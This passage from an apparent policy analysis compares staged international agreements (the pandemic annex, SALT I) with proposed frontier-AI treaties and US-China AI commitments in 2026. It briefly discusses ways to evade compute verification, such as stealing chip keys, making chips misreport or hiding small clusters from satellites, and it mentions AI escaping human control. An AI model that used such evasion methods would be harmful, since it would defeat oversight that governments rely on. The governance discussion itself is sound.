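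Governments adopted the main text of the pandemic agreement without its annex, but no state can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex. In a May news release, WHO (2026) described finishing the annex as "necessary so countries can proceed with signature and ratification". The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer had no such condition, so states could ratify it before the Montreal Protocol was written. Because no state can yet sign the pandemic agreement, none has even a signatory's limited duty not to defeat its purpose.

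The bar on signing gives both sides leverage. Developing countries can hold back the whole agreement until they get acceptable terms on vaccines and other benefits. Developed countries can do the same over access to pathogens, and developing countries would then also lose the agreement's provisions on technology transfer and finance.

The two sides disagree mainly about how binding the benefits should be. Developing countries want laboratories and companies to sign a binding contract when they receive samples or data, so that access and benefits stay "interlinked", according to *WHA79: PABS negotiations extended* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026). Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan blame the delay largely on developed countries' reluctance to accept such contracts, though they write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the developing countries' position. The European Union's negotiator,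 Americo Zampetti, has blamed ideological polarization and warned that it could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). When talks reopened on 14 September, almost every regional group that spoke called for contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

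Governments had planned to finish the annex for the May 2026 assembly but ran out of time, and the assembly extended the talks by up to a year. Under the draft decision, quoted by Third World Network (2026), negotiators were to submit the annex to the May 2027 assembly, or to a special session in 2026 "if possible". In September they were still working on basic matters, including the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates said they had agreed there was "no reason for Parties to rush".

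The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, again without a finished annex. Negotiators reported "significant progress" on access and benefits and will meet again in January, February and March, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). That schedule makes a special session in 2026 very unlikely. Governments still aim to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

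Even after the assembly adopts the annex, the pandemic agreement will need 60 ratifications. The high seas treaty took 27 months from adoption to reach that number. If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and states ratify at the same pace, the agreement will take effect in about September 2029, more than four years after its own adoption. Until then, even the undisputed parts will not bind any government.

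Adopting the main text early has helped the negotiations, because negotiators no longer have to defend every other article while they argue about the annex. But it has not yet put any measure into effect.

### The paired agreements of SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to start with a separate treaty on missile defences. The United States, worried about the growing Soviet missile force, wanted to limit offensive weapons too. In May 1971 they compromised and agreed to negotiate a treaty on defences together with some limits on offensive weapons.

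President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date and allowed each country two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement roughly froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and submarines. It was to last five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures".

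The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with about 1,700. Its short term made this easier for Americans to accept. The United States had more bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit, but many in Congress would have objected to making the difference in launchers permanent.

American negotiators also worried that once the Soviet Union had a permanent treaty on defences, it might lose interest in further limits on offensive weapons. On 9 May 1972, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared that failure to reach a fuller agreement on those weapons within five years could jeopardize his country's supreme interests. If that happened, he said, it "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty".

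Smith chose words that matched the treaty's withdrawal clause, which let either country leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of that country (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). In his declaration, he warned the Soviet government how the United States might use this right, but the declaration did not change the treaty or bind the Soviet Union.

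The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before the United States and the Soviet Union had completed a treaty to replace it, although they had outlined equal limits in 1974. Both governments announced separately that they would keep observing the expired limits while they negotiated, and the United States did not withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a fuller agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both countries broadly kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986. A fuller treaty limiting offensive weapons, START, entered into force only in December 1994.

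Smith's warning had lost much of its force by 1977 because the United States no longer had much use for the freedom to build missile defences. Congress had voted in 1975 to shut down the only American site, in North Dakota. Leaving the treaty would have freed the Soviet Union to build more defences, while the United States had no plans to build any. A threat to withdraw could put pressure on the Soviet Union only if the United States might prefer to leave.

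The United States did withdraw in 2002, but for a different reason. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke recounts. By then a treaty limiting offensive weapons had been in force for more than seven years.

### When talks on the rest fail

| Agreement | Early part | Unfinished part | If talks fail | Outcome so far |
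|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries subsidies (2022) | Bans in force since September 2025 | Rules on subsidies that cause overcapacity and overfishing | The bans lapse in September 2029, unless members decide otherwise | Full negotiations due to resume in 2027 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Main text adopted | Annex on pathogens and benefits | The agreement never opens for signature | Governments aim to finish the annex by May 2027 |
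| SALT I (1972) | Permanent treaty on missile defences; five-year limits on offensive weapons | Fuller limits on offensive weapons | The treaty on defences continues, but the United States claims a right to leave it | No fuller agreement by 1977; the United States stayed until 2002 |

These arrangements put pressure on governments at different times. WTO members already have the bans in force and lose nothing by waiting until 2029 approaches, so Fearon's model would predict a slow start. WHO members go without the whole agreement from the first day, yet delegates saw no reason to rush, perhaps because governments notice the lack of a pandemic agreement mainly during a pandemic.

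A right to leave puts the least pressure on the talks and poses the least risk to the early measure. The measure does not end automatically, and a government that wants to end it has to act openly and take the blame. A hotline for AI incidents is the measure best suited to this arrangement. If the hotline expired because two governments had failed to agree on a compute cap, they would lose it just when their relations were probably getting worse.

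If one side gains much more than the other from the early part, an expiry date makes more sense. Suppose state X sells chips to state Y while they negotiate over inspections. X could limit the sales to two years and renew them only if the two have agreed on inspections. Y would then have a reason to keep negotiating, and X would lose little if the sales ended. But Y would keep the chips it had already bought.

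### Choosing the term and the notice period

Finke applies these questions to a treaty that caps the computation used to train an AI model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, and that a few weaker states outside the treaty could still develop frontier AI. He also assumes that no party can physically stop another from breaking the cap, so the main reason to comply is reputation.

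Finke's main concern is how the treaty should end or loosen. A "relaxation condition" raises the cap once it is met, and a "termination condition" ends the treaty for good. He judges each possible condition by whether it tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell that it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. A fixed end date is easy for everyone to verify but tracks the danger poorly, because AI may be no safer when the date arrives.

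Finke therefore recommends a treaty in two stages. The cap would apply at once for five years, while a new organization worked out the conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke borrows the idea of deferring difficult rules from the ozone treaties, but he would defer only the rules for loosening the cap, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

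Finke does not calculate the five-year term in detail, but one consideration is how quickly a fixed cap goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, as in the earlier example, then after five years the cap would allow models with abilities that needed 32 times the limit when it was set. After seven years, the figure would be 128 times. This favours a short term or a cap that governments can lower during the term.

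The time needed for negotiation is a reason to give the treaty a longer term. WHO members have spent more than a year on a single annex, even though they already had an organization with staff and meeting rooms. Governments with a three-year AI treaty might spend most of it setting up a new organization and have little time left to discuss its proposals.

A fixed term also affects whether states comply near its end. In the earlier example, a state that cheated on commitment A gained 4 at once but lost 12 in future cooperation. In the final year of a fixed term, it loses that 12 only if the agreement would otherwise have been renewed. It therefore complies if the chance of renewal is at least 4/12, or one in three. If renewal looks less likely, each state expects the other to cheat in the last year, which gives both less reason to comply in the year before.

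Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to hold them. The treaty's members want to be free of the cap before this state catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale one was 12 months. He therefore recommends four months' notice, because with a longer period a member could still be bound by the cap when its new rival began training.

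Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, while the Paris Agreement requires a year. Finke notes that his figure would change if data centres became quicker to build, or if members could reliably predict or prevent such projects.

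The scenario leaves out the members that stay. If the United States gave four months' notice and then trained a model for 90 days, China would have about seven months between the notice and the finished model. The Chinese government might want longer, to prepare or to persuade the Americans to stay. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it reversed its decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many governments still do not recognize that withdrawal as valid.

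A longer notice period therefore protects members better from each other but less well from outsiders. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That might make sense for the members as a group, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other not to cheat, with no legal way out if circumstances changed. Governments could instead set a long notice period and shorten it if a joint body confirmed that an outside state was building a large enough data centre.

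### Parties that prefer expiry

A deadline encourages agreement only among governments that want the early measure to continue. A government that wants it to end can attend every meeting and object to each proposal until the deadline passes.

Suppose a five-year compute cap is about to expire, and a two-year extension is worth 6 to state X and -1 to state Y, which expects to take the lead once the cap is gone. If both must agree to an extension, Y can refuse or demand compensation worth between 1 and 6. Y could make the same demand if the extension were worth +2 to it, as long as X believed Y was willing to let the cap expire.

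If the cap continued unless both states agreed to end it, Y would have much less bargaining power. To leave, it would have to withdraw openly, claim extraordinary events and wait out the notice period. Finke's proposal gives more power to a state that prefers expiry, because the cap ends after year five without a new agreement. He suggests a variation that would require only some members to approve the move to the next stage. This would stop smaller states from holding up the rest, but the United States and China would surely both insist on being among those members.

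Japan used a treaty's end date in this way in the 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of five countries' fleets and gave Japan a smaller share of large warships than Britain or the United States. Any of them could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but it could not end before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

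The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term worked differently, because a majority of the parties could decide what happened next and could only choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. States without nuclear weapons could still use the 1995 decision to press for a test ban, but no single state could end the treaty by refusing to vote for an extension. In the WTO, by contrast, one member could block both the second fisheries agreement and the decision to save the first.

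If WTO members are confident that the General Council will keep the fisheries agreement in force at the last minute, the deadline puts little pressure on them to finish the second agreement. If they are not confident, a member that objects to the new rules can ask for concessions in exchange for agreeing to keep the first agreement in force.

Companies can also exploit a deadline. Finke points out that developers who expect a cap to end can use its last years to prepare for larger training runs. They might buy chips and build data centres without breaking the cap, then train far larger models as soon as it expired. Governments might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. The expiry date would also give companies and other interested groups an obvious time to lobby governments about renewal.

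Replacing the date with conditions would create different ways to manipulate the agreement. If governments agreed to raise the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap where it was could cause an incident. Companies that wanted it raised might focus on meeting the conditions as written without making their models much safer.

Governments could reduce the reward for blocking an extension by letting the cap rise gradually if they fail to agree. Finke imagines raising the cap in a series of steps, and governments could use the same steps here. After five years, the cap might double each year until they reached a new agreement, instead of disappearing. A state that wanted the cap gone would gain less by stalling, and the others would still have some limit in place while they negotiated.

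## What has been proposed and agreed for frontier AI

Researchers have published several plans for an international agreement on frontier AI. The plans differ in how much governments must settle before any limit takes effect. The most demanding plan would bring nearly all its limits into force together. Others would start with audits of AI companies, a register of chips or an emergency deal lasting about three months. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than any of these plans proposes, mostly in short statements after presidential meetings.

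### MIRI's comprehensive agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think the halt could last decades.

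The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since developers had already passed it by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many operations. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or could help people evade the checks.

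These limits form a package because each is easier to get around without the others. A pause is likewise weaker if only some countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. The council could amend the treaty by consensus, and amendments would take effect without a vote by the other parties. This would prevent smaller states from holding up changes, but the United States or China could still block any change.

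Leaving would be much harder than under most treaties. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends, and remove or disable its large chip clusters before it left. Other parties could still take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that they could not readily find exit conditions this strict in earlier treaties. A government could reasonably worry more about signing such a treaty than about any single limit in it.

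An appendix describes how governments might get there in six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend as such:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration. They rule out some uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
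2. Officials set up secure communication channels. The two governments exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds it safely.

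The first two stages are severable from the rest. A government could exchange reports on its data centres for years without accepting any cap. The limits are bundled, because governments negotiate them all in stage three and put them into force in stage four. The appendix gives no date or condition for moving from one stage to the next, so nothing would prevent the two governments from stopping after stage two.

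Some of the early steps would make the later ones easier. Reports on data centres and notices of training runs contain the kinds of information inspectors would need to check a cap. A promise about cyberattacks would help less, because neither side would practise counting chips.

MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence. The draft puts everything in one text, but MIRI expects that governments would use several treaties. It cites nuclear weapons, for which governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START separately. MIRI still advises against taking smaller steps first, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand. Each state would have only 120 days after the treaty took effect to move its chip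 clusters into declared facilities.

This advice would require the treaties to take effect at about the same time. The nuclear example is a poor guide to doing that quickly, because governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956 but did not sign START until 1991.

The earlier draft lets a majority of a 15-member council make most decisions, so the United States and China could both lose a vote on the training limit. The later draft gives each of them a veto, which they would be much more likely to accept.

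### A pause that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, in which governments would agree in advance on what would stop a particular large training run instead of banning all of them. The treaty would set a threshold of training computation, above which developers would have to let government AI safety institutes test their models during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

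The treaty would also require audits of how developers protect their systems and manage risk. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use. States would track chips and allow inspections. All these commitments would be in one treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues think could work only if both the United States and China joined.

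They leave the exact threshold to the safety institutes. This could save a lot of time, because the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. But it would shift some of the bargaining to how the institutes decide.

The pause is only as reliable as the tests, which are still immature. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. The proposal also contains two standards that conflict when a test is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so an inconclusive test would stop the project. But the duty to pause arises when an institute determines that the model does pose such a risk, which would let the project continue. Negotiators would have to choose one standard, and developers would surely prefer the second.

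Security rules may allow a testing institute to examine closely only models built in its own country, so states would have to accept each other's results. China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organizations did similar work between them. An American institute might have to stop an American company while trusting its Chinese counterparts to be equally strict.

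Scholefield and colleagues write that, before the treaty is in place, governments can order security and governance audits, make cloud companies identify their customers, and require AI companies to report incidents. The researchers expect incident reports to increase support for a treaty, since the public and politicians may act only after they see concrete harm. This contrasts with the worry that an early agreement relieves public pressure.

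### Four institutions and one incentive

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building an agreement more gradually, through four institutions that could each start small. The first is national regulation of the largest training runs. Companies would first notify their government of a planned run, and later have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps get approval. Voluntary safety tests could similarly become a condition for releasing a model.

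The second institution is an international agency that would align these national rules and check them. Its work would start with testing by the existing safety institutes and end with inspections of data centres. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would begin by giving each advanced chip an identification number and registering its location. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the largest models. It would begin with a pilot, and agreements with adversaries would come in its last phase.

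The four measures are severable at first. A country can require companies to report training runs before any international agency exists, and a chip register can work without a joint project. The measures would become linked later, when states could no longer import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulations. The ozone treaties similarly used trade restrictions to get countries to accept a protocol that was legally optional.

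The incentive depends on a few countries controlling the supply of chips, and Belfield has good evidence that they do. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons each have between 6 and 59. The incentive is weaker for China, which is building its own chip industry and has bought few of the American chips it could get. A threat to withhold chips would put more pressure on a country with no chip industry, but such a country is much less likely to train a frontier model.

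Belfield expects that building these institutions may take years or decades. The plan sets no fixed point for governments to move to the next phase, and relies on each institution creating pressure to close loopholes in the others. This is another form of the stepping-stone argument, but a government that gains from a register may still refuse inspections, particularly if it already has the chips it needs.

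### A quick deal to make time for a better one

A 2026 essay, *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, assumes instead that there will be little time to negotiate. Its author expects governments to act only when a president suddenly becomes alarmed, and thinks the talks would then resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

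The plan begins with an emergency period of two to four weeks, in which the American government decides what to do and reaches an interim deal with China. That deal would gain about three months. Governments would put strict requirements on the largest data centres to delay any system capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI with little human help. Most of this would rely on presidential powers and would not require Congress to act first. American AI companies would sign a voluntary charter and check each other's compliance.

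A durable agreement would follow the interim deal, with more countries, better verification and probably a role for Congress. After that, governments could allow superintelligence if they knew how to build it safely and had enough support. The plan ties limits on the two countries together from the start but leaves almost everything else until later. Governments would move to the second phase mainly through a large programme to develop verification during the interim deal.

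*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary by Choussat and Khoja in AI Frontiers, explains how governments could verify a deal to slow AI development using staff they already have. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could visit data centres, question employees, and read messages, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Companies already log most of this information for their own purposes.

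With that access, inspectors could look for AI systems doing research without human supervision. They could also enforce limits on post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills in areas such as coding. Choussat and Khoja think inspections alone might support many years of delay.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends preparing before anyone negotiates a limit. Its recommendation responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to make such "pacing" possible. IFP wants experts to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing models.

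IFP also proposes using the official talks with China to write guidelines and prepare verification, and having the American government help build a data centre designed for verification. These steps would sacrifice little if the danger proves smaller than people fear. They also leave open whether either government would accept a limit once a threshold was crossed.

### Whether a weakly checked deal is safe

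Critics of a quick deal say the United States should make no agreement until it has a verification system that China cannot cheat. Inspectors would see valuable secrets, so governments would want technology that checks compliance without revealing those secrets, and that technology is not ready. A determined government might steal the secret keys that protect a chip or make the chip misreport its work. If China could do this, an American pause would let it catch up.

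*The Scramble* replies that waiting for perfect verification wastes time when a simple deal could pay for developing it. By its author's estimate, fewer than 100 people now work seriously on verification, and the number could rise a hundredfold or more if governments treated it as an emergency. Until better verification is ready, governments would use intelligence services, satellites and inspections, which they already trust.

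A short term also limits what the United States could lose. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies had stopped. If China trained in secret for all three months of the deal, it would still be at least seven months from that point when the deal ended. If the American lead were only six months, as Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025, the United States would still keep half of it.

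China has no such protection. An American company that cheated for three months would extend its lead, and might reach the systems that the deal was meant to delay. China might therefore demand stronger checks than the United States would, although most of the public argument is about Chinese cheating. The essay raises the question of what would make China trust a deal but does not settle it.

The reply also becomes weaker if the deal lasts longer than planned. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need up to two years to design and test one important device for checking chips. More money could shorten this, but if the work took the full two years, governments would have to renew a three-month deal seven times. By then, secret training in China could have erased the American lead. Each renewal would also give the side that preferred expiry a chance to ask for concessions.

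Choussat and Khoja answer the worry about company secrets by arguing that inspectors would reveal little that a rival could not already get when employees change jobs, spies bribe insiders, or hackers break into networks. This is probably true of some research ideas, but it is less convincing for code that inspectors could read every day. China would also learn more from the exchange, since American companies are ahead.

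Choussat and Khoja compare their AI inspectors with the Russians and Americans who counted warheads at each other's bases. Counting warheads teaches an inspector very little about how to build one, but an AI inspector who understood the work well enough to catch a violation could also take home some of the methods. The two governments could reduce this risk by limiting what inspectors see, but the inspectors would then catch fewer violations.

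Inspectors inside known companies would not find a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for one by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 10,000 H100s are usually large enough to see from above. The 3,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would draw only about 2 megawatts (3,000 × 700 watts), so satellites could easily miss them.

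A few thousand chips could be enough to exceed a low cap, but they are much less likely to produce a self-improving AI system in three months. Weak verification is therefore easier to justify for a brief deal that covers only the largest projects than for MIRI's limits. The brief deal lets development continue until shortly before the dangerous point, so governments that chose it would also have to recognize when to stop.

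### Singapore's framework convention

In September 2026, Singapore raised the idea of a framework convention on AI at the United Nations. The idea matters mainly because it came from a government, while most other plans came from researchers.

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a framework convention with nine possible protocols, covering AI's benefits, its global risks and how the world should make decisions about it. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, only an international laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and governments would prohibit anything above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. A state could join the framework without accepting either rule.

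Other researchers doubt that governments can agree on any treaty soon. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect progress to come first from non-binding declarations and from different groups of states joining different initiatives. This is the most severable approach, because a government can support one declaration and ignore the next, but it gives other governments very little to rely on.

The plans compare as follows.

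| Plan | What it ties together | What could start first | What leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training, chips and research | Declarations, secure channels and exchanges of information | American and Chinese agreement on the full set of limits |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same kinds of limits, probably in several treaties | Nothing smaller recommended | Governments accept the danger and negotiate |
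| Scholefield and colleagues | Tests, audits, reporting and a duty to pause | Company audits, customer checks and incident reports | A finding of unacceptable risk triggers a pause |
| Belfield | Chip imports and certified national regulation | National rules, safety tests and a chip register | Each institution adds stricter checks |
| *The Scramble* | American and Chinese limits on the largest projects | A deal of about three months | Better verification and wider political support |
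| IFP | Dangerous kinds of research and a shift of resources | Guidelines and verification research | A company crosses an agreed threshold |
| Singapore's framework convention | General duties and shared institutions | The convention itself | States accept protocols |

Nearly all of these plans require the United States and China to agree at some point. The two governments' first steps have been similar to the first two stages in MIRI's appendix, though the governments have not adopted that plan.

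### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments' accounts recorded that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow enough that neither side had to give anything up. Neither accepted inspections, and the statement did not ban AI from other parts of a nuclear force, such as systems that warn of an attack.

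Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and met Xi again in September. After the September meeting, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) described a US announcement on 25 September of a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

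The US and Chinese governments both confirmed that they would hold the dialogue, but they gave it different names. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

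The talks seem to have started on time. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he described the agreement as one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

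Bessent's wording leaves the commitment unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which covers far fewer cases. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would violate the first version but might not violate the second. He also said no major operation should begin without a person "involved", which is weaker than requiring a person to decide. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) summarized this as humans making the final decisions, which is a stronger rule than the words it quoted.

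China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description, but the passage does not mention military operations, and it reports a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described an agreement.

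Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He also said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He did not list the guardrails.

| Date | American account | Chinese account |
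|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| September 2026 | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions; Trump: joint guardrails and moderate regulations | Xi: prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the military commitment would work. The two governments could start by publishing the same text in both languages and defining what counts as a major operation. This would help even without inspections, because each military would know what the other had promised.

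The United States and China both have reasons to keep the promise loose. On 30 September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In October, the United States voted at the United Nations against negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. The Shenzhen statement let both countries support human involvement in general terms without accepting a treaty that other states could help write.

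The incident channel is easier to put into practice. The two governments need to choose who answers, decide which incidents to report and test the line. They can do this before they settle the military commitment, including what counts as a major operation. The G20 summit, which the United States is due to host in Miami in December, would be a natural occasion to announce these details if officials have worked them out.

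### Chip rules and safety talks in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The meeting took place anyway, and Bessent said afterwards that competition with China would not affect the understanding on military AI.

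This is some evidence that the two governments can discuss safety while the United States tightens its chip rules. It fits the views of Singer, who opposes trading chips for safety, and McGuire, who would combine narrow talks with tighter controls. IFP similarly recommends stricter chip controls alongside joint work on verification. China could have refused to discuss AI in Shenzhen if it had insisted on linking the issues, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

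But in the example, China gave up almost nothing by agreeing that humans should be involved in major operations, so it would have had little reason to withhold agreement over chips. It would have more reason to withhold agreement to foreign inspectors in its data centres.

China also had other reasons to hold the meeting. It was hosting the summit, and Trump and Xi discussed trade and nuclear weapons as well as AI, according to Frudd. Xi could have accepted the chip rules quietly to protect something he wanted on another subject. If so, the tracks were less separate than they looked. The public statements show no sign of such a deal, but governments do not always announce them.

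Beijing may not have cared much about the chips. The best American chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply. He also said China was many years behind, though as an American official defending the policy he had a reason to say so. If the restrictions had hurt more, China might have reacted more strongly.

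The timing also cannot show what the talks would have produced without the new rules. China may have been ready to offer details on the incident channel and then decided against it. Triolo objects that tighter controls make China less willing to cooperate on technical matters, and this kind of loss would not appear in a public statement. The next rounds of the dialogue will be a better test, because technical experts would have to share information that each side might prefer to keep private.

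### American opposition to global control

The United States has been much more willing to talk to China about AI than to accept international authority over it. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump was open to moderate regulation after Shenzhen, but he described it as something he and Xi would work out together.

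This position is a serious obstacle to Singapore's proposal if the convention would create a strong international institution. The obstacle is smaller if the convention only gives governments a place to meet and negotiate protocols, since the United States could join the convention and refuse the protocols. An earlier American administration was willing to sign a general framework, the Council of Europe's AI convention.

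Middle powers, which have diplomatic influence but do not lead in AI, have also issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Such a declaration can put a subject on the agenda, but it cannot limit companies in the United States or China. Middle powers would have more influence if they controlled something AI developers needed, such as equipment for making chips. Scher and colleagues would consider giving states with such leverage a seat beside the United States and China. The other states could still begin with measures that do not require American or Chinese consent, including audits of companies operating in their territory and a shared system for reporting incidents.
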